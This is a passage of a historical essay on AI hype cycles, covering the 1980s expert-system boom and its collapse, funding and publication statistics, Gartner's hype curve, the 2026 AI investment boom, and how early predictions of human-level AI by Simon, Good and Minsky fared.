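By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Assuming, for illustration, that each cost 100,000 dollars a year, the total would have been about 6 million, far less than either estimate of the savings. DEC could afford this because it had one large, repetitive task in which mistakes were expensive. Most companies had no such task. Haigh points out that firms bought software to automate expertise, then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it, at wages the boom had driven up.

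Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that many expert systems addressed only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so even a perfect diagnostic program would have saved little time. Expert systems were also brittle (unreliable outside the cases their rules covered), and they could not learn. Four prominent companies, Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp, sold consulting and shells (expert system software without the domain knowledge). Customers who bought a shell still had to supply the knowledge, and acquiring it was the expensive part.

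The technique survived as rule processing in products from Oracle and other database companies, where few people thought of it as AI. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold and disputed idea and reached the market through start-ups close to universities. Those start-ups thrived, so excitement and university spin-offs don't predict a crash by themselves. The difference was what ordinary customers could do with the product.

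### Japan's Fifth Generation and the Western responses

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan with a budget of about $850 million. The ministry wanted computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical statements and the computer searches for a proof, and they designed machines to run many of these searches at once. The project ended in 1992 without reaching those goals.

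Other countries responded immediately. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. He was not a neutral adviser, because he had co-founded three companies in the field. Britain's Alvey Programme had about 350 million pounds for AI and other computing research, and the European Community started a research programme called ESPRIT. A group of American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to do joint research.

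DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. By 1985 it had 92 projects at 60 institutions. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers were fast enough, and it spent part of the money on building faster computers.

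That assumption failed in several places. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. In the same year Jack Schwartz took charge of the agency's computing office, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI severely. General budget cuts under President Reagan also reduced what the programme could attempt. The initiative as a whole missed its target, but some of its parts were very useful. Speech recognition progressed well, and Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, another DARPA-funded vehicle project, provided a basis for later self-driving cars. A planning program called DART organised military transport for the Gulf War of 1991, and its admirers claim it saved more than DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years.

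### Lisp machines and Cyc

Most American AI programs were written in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two MIT spinoffs, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it, and Texas Instruments and Xerox entered the market too. Then general-purpose workstations caught up in speed, as makers such as Sun Microsystems could spread their costs over many more customers. Software companies adapted Lisp to these cheaper machines. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed.

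The collapse of the Lisp machine market is weak evidence that AI failed, though people often list it among AI's failures. Customers who stopped buying Lisp machines could still run the same AI programs on Sun workstations. The specialised machines lost to cheaper computers, and would have lost even if expert systems had been a lasting success.

Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat led at MCC from the early 1980s, was much more ambitious than an ordinary expert system. Lenat wanted to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as the sizes of toy boxes and pens in Bar-Hillel's example. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, he hoped, the program could learn the rest by reading.

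Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than 500 million dollars from MCC for Cyc, but these numbers look far too high for that project alone. With 400 researchers, Lenat would have used up his 2,000 person-years in five years, yet Cyc was far from its goal when MCC began to break up in 1994. MCC also worked on chip design and on how people use computers. Over the eleven years from 1983 to 1994, 500 million dollars would pay for 400 people at about 114,000 dollars each a year, a plausible budget for a whole research organisation. The figures probably describe all of MCC, so they are not a reliable measure of what Cyc cost.

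The project moved to a private company, which still develops and licenses Cyc. The system now has about 30 million rules, but it never became able to take over its own education. Haigh thinks one reason may be that people could not make so large a body of knowledge consistent.

### The 1984 panel on "The Dark Ages of AI"

Some researchers expected trouble. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel discussion at its annual meeting, and its magazine printed the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case five years ahead, which he said some people called the "AI Winter". He added that he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

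The scenario had several parts, and they came true to different degrees:

| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" | DARPA dropped its vehicle in 1987 and cut AI, but the programme continued until 1993 and had some successes |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project missed its main goals but ran until 1992, and the ministry then started another computing programme |
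| Every start-up fails | Most makers of Lisp machines had failed by the early 1990s, but the four expert-system companies named above lasted at least until the late 1990s |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox gave up Lisp machines, while DEC still had 59 people on its expert systems in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Funding fell, but sponsors still paid for specific applications such as image understanding |
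| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

Haigh overstates the case in writing that the apocalypse took place "just as described". The predicted decline did come, but it was slower and less complete than the worst case, and some of the companies outlived it by decades.

John McDermott, the builder of XCON, was also on the panel and argued almost the opposite, although popular accounts sometimes attribute the warning to him. He described four kinds of mistaken expectation, about what AI programs could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects succeeded and how well the finished programs performed. He thought that in each case disappointed customers would become better informed and carry on. When an audience member asked for successful systems other than his own, he named several but admitted that he did not know how much the companies used them.

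Roger Schank of Yale worried that big companies were forming AI groups from people who had read a book on the subject, and that when those groups disappointed them, the companies' presidents would complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was more optimistic. He correctly expected a shake-out among makers of machines and expert systems, but he thought government money would continue and probably grow. Three years before Schwartz took over, Ohlander put the chances that DARPA would drop AI work again, as it had dropped speech understanding in the 1970s, at "nil".

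B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University made a more technical criticism. He said people looked at existing systems and extrapolated that all they needed was more of the same, with 30,000 rules or 50,000 frames (structured descriptions of objects) on faster machines. Strategic Computing relied on a similar hope. That hope resembles the present argument for scaling, with the large difference that people then had to write every extra rule by hand.

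### Was the boom about general intelligence?

Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concludes that the AI hype of the 1980s was mainly about narrow programs with commercial uses, though he calls the evidence mixed (Muehlhauser 2016). People who cite the decade against forecasts of AGI usually assume that researchers were promising AGI then, which he doubts.

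The systems companies bought fit his view. By the late 1980s, the chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems, which saved it an estimated 10 million dollars a year, or about 100,000 dollars each. These were useful office tools. The writer Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that during the excitement broad AI still seemed many years away to him, but systems that captured an expert's decisions on a narrow task suddenly seemed close.

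A 1982 article in the business magazine *Fortune* opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution and asked whether researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough". Muehlhauser regards this opening as a hook. Most of the article described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. It quoted the MIT researcher Patrick Winston, who feared that romantic expectations would again lead to disappointment, and it predicted many more years of work before computer thought rose "above the idiot level". In 1984 the same author called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering but expected them to improve on human experts in only a few specialised uses. Both articles are sober, but they reflect one journalist's judgement more than two independent assessments.

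Muehlhauser also looked at a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power until it matched an estimate for the human brain, and had little to do with expert systems. The small number is limited evidence that researchers were not widely promising general intelligence in those two decades. Muehlhauser notes that much of the collection came from a few connected circles of futurists and from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search through Japanese or military documents might have found more forecasts, and researchers may also have promised general intelligence without giving a date.

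The government programmes are the main evidence against him. The Fifth Generation's list of goals covered much of human intelligence. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, the historians of Strategic Computing, write that its planners imagined a machine that would see, hear, speak and think like a human. Lenat also wanted more than a narrow tool. Some outsiders misunderstood the products on sale. Schank told the panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems and believed that these systems contained everything a person knew.

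Schank's own remarks suggest the opposite. In 1984 he recalled that, ten years earlier, a colleague had told him he was promising too much, and he had replied that he could do it in ten years. He had not done it, and now said he might not manage it in fifty. He complained that the field had forgotten it was "nowhere near the solution". A leading researcher would be unlikely to have said this to a hall full of colleagues if they had all been forecasting human-level machines.

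Muehlhauser is probably right about the commercial boom, which involved most of the companies and customers, but less right about the national programmes. The crash is therefore a fair precedent for investors who expect a promising technology to pay off quickly in ordinary companies. It also shows that sponsors can fund a broad vision because of narrow successes. It is a poor test of researchers' forecasts of when AGI would arrive, because few researchers are known to have made any.

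### Research under other names

At the 1984 panel, before the money ran out, a man from one of the fifty largest American companies said that his group was already moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI". After the crash, many researchers also renamed their work, calling it informatics, machine learning, pattern recognition or data mining. Some wanted to avoid a damaged name, while others had never felt at home in a field that had come to mean symbolic programs. The field's textbooks had narrowed in the same way.

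The most important advance in neural networks came just before the winter. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method of training a network's inner layers. Others had already discovered it in various forms. It uses units whose output rises smoothly, for example *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)*, instead of switching abruptly as in Rosenblatt's units.

Take the smallest possible case, with an input *x*, one inner unit and one output unit. The inner unit computes *h = σ(ux)* and the output unit computes *y = σ(vh)*, where *u* and *v* are the weights. If the right answer is *t*, let the error be *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)². The chain rule of calculus gives the effect on the error of a small change in the inner weight:

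*dE/du* = (*y* − *t*) · *y*(1 − *y*) · *v* · *h*(1 − *h*) · *x*

From left to right, the factors are the size of the mistake, the sensitivity of the output unit, the weight between the two units, the sensitivity of the inner unit, and the input. The training program works backwards from the output and reuses the factors it has already calculated, so it can find the effect of every weight in a large network with little more computation than it takes to run the network. Minsky and Papert did not have this training method in 1969.

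The formula also shows why progress remained slow. A factor such as *h*(1 − *h*) is never larger than ¼. Each layer contributes another such factor, so ten layers can shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size unless the weights are large enough to compensate. The early layers then learn almost nothing. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem, and it was one reason networks with many layers remained difficult to train through the 1990s. Computers were also slow, and large collections of labelled examples were scarce.

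Statistical methods spread faster. Senator describes the hope that programs could learn knowledge from data, so that people would no longer have to write it by hand. Around 1990 researchers at IBM applied statistical methods to machine translation, which American sponsors had largely abandoned after the ALPAC report. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of *P(e) · P(f | e)*. The first term is the probability of *e* as an English sentence, and the second is the probability of *f* as its translation. The program estimated both from counts in the texts, so nobody had to write a dictionary or grammar.

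Similar methods dominated speech recognition, and companies used learning programs to detect fraud. In 1995 the AAAI sponsored a new data mining conference, which became independent in 1999. Google, Amazon and Facebook later used search and recommendation techniques that had originated in AI research. The public saw only a few of the results presented as AI. One was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and relied mainly on very fast search.

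AI did lose prestige, at least in the United States and Britain. Haigh notes that AI researchers won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1994, and that no one in the field won it again for sixteen years. He also warns against generalising from English-language history, because AI funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. But the award later went to Judea Pearl for methods of reasoning with probabilities that he had developed largely in the 1980s, and to Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks that dated back to the same decade. By 2010 researchers also had millions of labelled photographs from the internet and cheap graphics processors that could do many calculations at once. In 2012 a neural network trained with backpropagation clearly won a leading image-recognition contest.

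## Counts of people, publications and money: do they show a cycle?

Memoirs and official papers come mostly from famous laboratories and the agencies that funded them. To see whether a slump reached the rest of the field, historians can also track society membership, publications, printed mentions and budgets. These figures provide little evidence of a general slump in the 1970s and much stronger evidence of one after 1987, though some kept rising even then.

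### Members and mentions in the 1970s

Haigh's case against a "first AI winter" in Communications of the ACM relies mainly on two series of figures. One is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what people usually call the darkest years of the winter, it had 3,500.

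SIGART, the ACM's AI group, grew faster than the ACM as a whole between 1969 and 1978, which suggests that its growth reflected more than the general expansion of computing. The ACM's total membership rose by less than half in that period. Haigh's figures imply that about one ACM member in forty at most belonged to SIGART in 1969, compared with one in eleven in 1978.

Haigh's other series measures how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of scanned English books. Its growth stalled in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and continued through the 1970s, the decade of the supposed winter. He also cites the 1977 international AI conference, which drew nearly 1,000 people.

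These figures measure interest in AI better than they measure research. Anyone could join SIGART to read its bulletin, which described the AI community as including people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Several critics published books attacking AI in these years, and those books add to the count of mentions just as books promoting AI do. The conference figure covers only one year, so it shows the size of the field but not whether it was growing or shrinking. Haigh presents his two series as a first step and suspects that course enrolments and numbers of researchers would also show steady growth.

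### Money at the leading laboratories

One objection to these counts is that a few laboratories mattered far more than thousands of subscribers. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA supplied most American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute were the top tier of recipients. They also trained many of the people who taught AI elsewhere. At the 1977 conference, founders of the field, their former students and a student of one of those students gave six of the nine invited papers. A funding cut at these four laboratories could therefore slow research even while membership tripled.

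The cut may not have been large. The National Research Council found that DARPA funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell after 1969. But officials now wanted interim reports and tangible results, and they moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI badly. The Council relied mostly on published accounts and interviews with laboratory leaders, and its yearly figures for federal AI spending begin only in 1984, so its evidence is not enough to determine how much each laboratory lost in the 1970s.

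Nils Nilsson worked on the robot Shakey at SRI and had good reason to remember the 1970s as a bad time, but in *Boomtimes* (Nilsson, 2009) he dates a boom to roughly 1975 to 1985. He accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused trouble for basic research, but writes that the promise of applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. In an interview article, *AI is So Hot, We've Forgotten All About the AI Winter* (Faggella, 2015), he is reported as recalling almost the opposite, a winter in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Nilsson's own book deserves more weight than the interviewer's paraphrase, but the contradiction is a reason to be careful about dating winters from recollections.

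Haigh is probably right that "winter" does not fit the field as a whole, since its membership was growing several times as fast as that of its parent society. The word does describe what happened to machine translation, British AI and robotics at SRI.

### The slump after 1987

For the later period, the same word count suggests a winter. Haigh reports in *Communications of the ACM* that by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak in the late 1980s, and that the rate was still falling. The phrase "expert systems", at its peak as common as "artificial intelligence", fell faster. Barbara Grosz, president of the AAAI from 1993 to 1995, recalls in *Whither AI* (2005) that concern about a winter continued in those years.

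Federal money turned later than the market did. The National Research Council gives these figures for American government funding of AI research, including the Strategic Computing programme:

| Year | Basic research (millions of dollars) | Applied research (millions of dollars) | Total (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 |
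| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257 |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 |

Consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent over these four years, so the real increase was more than twofold. Growth almost stopped in 1987, the year the Lisp machine market collapsed, but the total did not fall. DARPA's own spending on basic AI research fell from 44 to 36 million dollars in 1988, while its spending on applied research rose. The series ends too early to cover the worst years. A separate DARPA budget for information sciences, which included some basic AI research, shrank from 35 million dollars in 1991 to 22 million in 1996.

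AI-related patents, by contrast, increased. The United States issued about 100 in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, mostly to large companies such as IBM and Hitachi. Part of the rise came from new rules that made algorithms easier to patent, and a patent may protect work done years earlier. But companies do not usually pay to patent techniques they consider worthless. AI teaching did not decline either. The ACM's model curriculum of 1968 offered AI as an advanced elective, while the 1991 version prescribed nine lecture hours of AI and robotics for every computer science student.

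Mentions of "artificial intelligence" could fall while patents rose because many researchers had stopped calling their work AI. During the 2010s, "machine learning" became more common in Google's books than "artificial intelligence" or even "computer science". Counting the older phrase therefore exaggerates how far the work declined. The count is better evidence that the AI label had lost its appeal, which matters to anyone raising money under it.

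The slump was also not worldwide. *Hangul and the "Spring" of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (Shin, 2018) counts South Korean publications from 1981 to 2000. Articles generally increased through the supposed winter, while books increased less evenly, with some sharp dips. A group of researchers had come home in 1985, mostly from American universities, and founded the country's first AI association. With money from government and industry, they and others tried to make computers read handwritten Korean. This is difficult because many characters differ by only a small stroke, so some researchers turned to neural networks. In 1994 South Korea hosted an international conference on neural information processing with 300 papers from twenty countries.

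Shin's keywords included "brain" and "neuro", so the counts probably contain some medicine and biology. South Korea had also barely begun to make computers in the early 1980s, and growth is easy from such a low base. Her evidence rules out a global winter, but not a slump across the countries that had led the field. In 1986 the association's chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, complained in its newsletter about inflated success stories, but research still grew, which counts against the view that booms always depend on exaggeration.

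### Do two slumps make a cycle?

Even if both winters count in full, two cases are too few to show whether booms always end in slumps or only sometimes do. If each boom had only an even chance of ending in a slump, two booms in a row would still both end in one a quarter of the time. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, there was only one general slump.

The timing is no more regular. Fourteen years separate the Lighthill report from the collapse of the Lisp machine market, but fourteen years after that, in 2001, there was no AI boom to end. The two episodes were also not independent, since the same agency, the same few laboratories and the same symbolic approach dominated both.

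A cycle might still be real but irregular if some mechanism keeps producing it. Researchers who depend on a few sponsors have a reason to promise too much, the sponsors eventually notice, and the next generation starts again with a new method. Something like this happened with DARPA. But researchers in other branches of computing made extravagant promises to similar sponsors and kept them. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that graphics, databases and communication by computer eventually surpassed the optimistic forecasts of the 1960s. Extravagant promises therefore lead to a bust only if the method can't fulfill them before sponsors lose patience.

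Another problem with drawing one curve through the whole history is that expert systems and modern neural networks share the name "artificial intelligence" but hardly any technique. A curve that rises with expert systems, falls, and rises again with neural networks shows how work under that name fared more than how any single technology did.

### Tests of Gartner's chart

With its chart, Gartner makes the broader claim that new technologies in general pass through a peak, a trough and a recovery. In *The Hype Cycle Model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert checked this claim against Gartner's own technology data and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

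The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's "emerging technologies" charts from 2000 to 2016 for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved along the curve even roughly as expected. Gartner's analysts choose and place the entries by judgement, so a technology may disappear because it failed, because it was renamed or because the analysts lost interest.

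In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of the technologies it traced went from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide use. Many others became common without a crash. Of those that did fall into the trough, about six in ten never recovered. These journalists' estimates depend on what counts as excitement or wide use, but they are consistent with Mullany's conclusion that the full cycle is unusual.

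The results show that most technologies do not follow a pattern of peak excitement, crash and recovery. People who expect AI to crash because excitement is now at a peak are relying on that pattern, as are investors who expect any crash to end in a comfortable recovery.

### The present boom in the same terms

Mentions of AI have risen steeply again, but the money now comes from a different source. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that the earlier work was mostly academic and funded by governments, while today's is mostly commercial and funded by investors. He also notes that twentieth-century AI rarely left the laboratory, whereas large technology companies now use its successor throughout their products.

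After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon has since raised its plan to about 220 billion dollars, as Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, the four companies' 725 billion dollars is roughly a thousand times what the American government spent on AI research in 1988. The comparison is crude because most of this money buys buildings and chips, and not all of it is for AI.

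Revenue is growing quickly too, though the latest figures are less certain. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over 20 billion dollars in 2025, up from 6 billion in 2024 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). The newer figures come from unnamed sources. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) gives a figure that OpenAI has not confirmed. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (Reuters, 2026) cites a single source for the revenue of OpenAI's main rival at the end of July. Annualised figures also assume that revenue will stay at the level of a good month for a full year.

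Adoption by ordinary firms is slower. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on answers to the same US Census Bureau question reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). A firm that uses AI occasionally counts the same as one that has reorganised itself around it.

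Large companies have gone further in using AI, but without much visible profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with more than a billion dollars in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

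### Is a bust coming?

Jerry Kaplan co-founded Teknowledge, an expert-system company, during the AI boom of the 1980s. He thinks its business rested on wrong assumptions, and he believes the same of the AI industry today. At an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025), he said that this boom is "different just like last time" and predicted that the bubble would burst, with dire consequences for society. Adam Cheyer, a co-founder of the voice assistant Siri, was on the same panel and was much more optimistic about what AI will achieve, though he also thinks that timing decides whether a technology succeeds.

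Some arithmetic shows why people worry. If everything the four companies buy in 2026 lasted five years, those purchases would lose about 145 billion dollars in value each year. Another year of purchases on the same scale would add another 145 billion to the annual loss. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about 135 billion a year, if the unconfirmed reports are right, and they have to pay for staff and research as well as computing. The comparison leaves out that buildings last longer than chips, that the four companies have many other customers, and that they use AI to sell their own advertising and software. But it suggests that revenue must keep growing fast to justify the spending.

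Customers may also get less out of AI than their activity suggests. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes work by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. If more code does not lead to more software that people want, some customers will eventually cut their subscriptions.

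The same revenue is also evidence against a bust. The National Research Council put the whole North American market for expert systems in the late 1990s at about 250 million dollars a year. Today's two leading laboratories each reportedly earn far more than that in a week. Buyers of expert systems also had to hire specialists to write and maintain the rules, whereas anyone who can type a question can use a chatbot. And much of today's spending comes from companies with large profits from other businesses, so they can survive a bad investment that would have ruined Symbolics.

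Haigh wrote in late 2024 that few if any companies had yet shown major cost savings from generative AI, and that investment rested on faith that bigger language models would lead to AGI. Sales have since grown so much that this faith alone can't be supporting the boom, but it may still explain why the companies spend more than they earn. That makes a fall in share prices or a sharp cut in construction quite plausible, even if customers keep buying. As in the 1960s, a handful of organisations supply much of the money, so a change of mind at a few of them would affect the whole field.

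A financial bust would not by itself show that the technology had stalled. Haigh expects investors to lose money even if generative AI lives up to its promises, because investors in the most fashionable industries usually do. Railways transformed the United States, but excited European investors paid for far too many of them, and J. P. Morgan made a fortune in the 1880s by buying and merging struggling lines. Investors who were right about the internet still overpaid for Cisco, a maker of networking equipment that was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. When Haigh wrote, Cisco's sales and profits were higher than in 2000, but it was no longer among the fifty most valuable companies.

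The railway analogy is limited because a railway keeps working after its owners go bankrupt, while scaling needs new money for each larger model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost more than 100 million dollars, and in 2024 developers expected its successors to cost over a billion each. A bust could therefore slow progress even if the method still worked. If additional computation was still improving the models when the money ran out, that would point to a lack of funding rather than a failure of the method. Whoever bought the data centres cheaply could then carry on, as Morgan did with the railways.

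## Dated predictions of human-level AI and how they turned out

Anyone can compare dated predictions with what happened, so they are a better test than spending of whether people are right about when machines will match human intelligence. Several AI pioneers wrongly expected human-level machines before the end of the twentieth century. But some of their best-known statements were vaguer or more cautious than the usual quotations suggest, and a journalist may have invented the most extravagant one. Sceptics who thought particular tasks would stay out of reach have also been wrong, and the best-known forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 were mostly too low.

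### Simon's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon made the first famous set of predictions in 1957, in a talk he wrote with Allen Newell for a meeting of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan such things as production schedules. He told them that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with a known procedure. Most important decisions in a company are different. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words. Simon believed that heuristic programs would soon handle such problems too, and he predicted four things within ten years:

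- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

Simon had little evidence for his predictions, as the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show. He mentioned a program that could tell an O from an A, his own theorem-prover, a program that played decent checkers, a few that could play rudimentary chess, and a computer that designed small electric motors. Another computer, at the University of Illinois, composed music that a competent judge had called aesthetically interesting. Simon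 warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about 33,000-fold in that time. Simon was right that a computer could win, but he badly underestimated how much computation it would take. The mathematical theorem he predicted came about as late. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s, though people had chosen the problem for it.

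The prediction about music is harder to score because Simon did not specify which critics had to approve. Conversable Economist's extract of the psychology prediction stops at "qualitative statements", which would make the prediction almost impossible to get wrong. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote more of the sentence, and the full version is much stricter. Psychologists did borrow many ideas from computing, but most of their theories in 1967 were not about programs.

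Simon never retracted these predictions. In an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him where he had published the chess prediction. Simon supplied the reference and added that he considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. They hold up fairly well as a list of things computers would eventually do, but he had predicted them within ten years.

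In the same talk, he gave no date for his broadest claim. He said the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". People sometimes quote this as though it were a fifth ten-year prediction.

### What did Simon claim in 1960?

Three years later, Simon wrote about how automation would change companies and predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This may be the most quoted failed prediction in the history of AI, and scholars disagree about what it meant.

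In Communications of the ACM, Haigh treats Simon's prediction as a plain promise of human-level machines and quotes other passages from 1960 that support this reading. Simon expected "the technical capability of substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. He also thought that within a decade machines would duplicate the brain's abilities to solve problems and handle information.

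Muehlhauser is less sure that Simon meant anything like human-level intelligence, because Simon wrote in the surrounding text that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. These included physical work in rough surroundings, running some kinds of machinery, some unstructured problem-solving, and services that customers want a person to provide.

Comparative advantage, in economics, means being *relatively* better at something. Suppose a machine can write 1,000 invoices or repair 4 boilers in a day, while a worker can write 50 invoices or repair 2 boilers. The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time each takes to repair one boiler, the machine could write 250 invoices and the worker only 25, so a firm with a limited number of machines should leave the boilers to people.

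People would therefore keep a comparative advantage somewhere even if machines could do everything better, so the context does not soften Simon's claim as much as Muehlhauser suggests. Simon used "technologically" for what machines could do and "economically" for what people would go on doing, and Haigh is right that the technological claim failed. But Simon may have meant that someone could build a suitable machine for each job, rather than one machine that could do every job.

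The economist Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, offers a third reading of Simon's essay, mainly as a forecast of the division of labour in 1985, and thinks it held up remarkably well. By then machines had taken over much routine work, and people still did the jobs that needed judgement, dexterity or moving around in unpredictable places. But Haigh quotes a line in which Simon describes a larger share of the workforce becoming "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (mahouts are elephant drivers) and a smaller share becoming scientists and executives. If Simon meant this as a forecast, it was wrong, because the share of professionals and managers in the American workforce grew.

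### Good's moving date

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, predicted that AI would go beyond human level. He thought that once people had built a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. His estimate assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

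In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that the main problem in reaching human-level AI was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form, so he reasoned that most of the difficulty lay in the earlier part. He expected a machine with a baby's potential to be many times more expensive than the lizard-level one, and a machine with the potential of a baby Newton to be only slightly more expensive than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it its own workings and ask it to design its successor.

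Good guessed that human-level AI would arrive in 1978 and cost about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. He based the high figure on his estimate that the human cortex has ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred connections.

Good introduced the date with "for what it is worth". If he was wrong, he said, machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful" for finding information. They would translate languages and write music and poetry very quickly, but by the standards of gifted people most of the results would seem uninspired. This describes the language models of the early 2020s surprisingly well, though Good offered it as a disappointing and unlikely alternative.

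Good's next prediction was less specific. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he had drafted in 1963, began by claiming that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. In 1970 he moved his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had predicted in 1962. He was revising his estimate in response to slow progress, but no such machine existed by 2004, the end of his final range.

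### Minsky and the *Life* quotation

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his survey of the field from January 1961, Marvin Minsky wrote that "we are on the threshold of an era" that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and might dominate, but in the next sentence he declined to guess about the future. Elsewhere that year he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016, so if he meant his own lifetime, it did not happen, though he had said only that it might.

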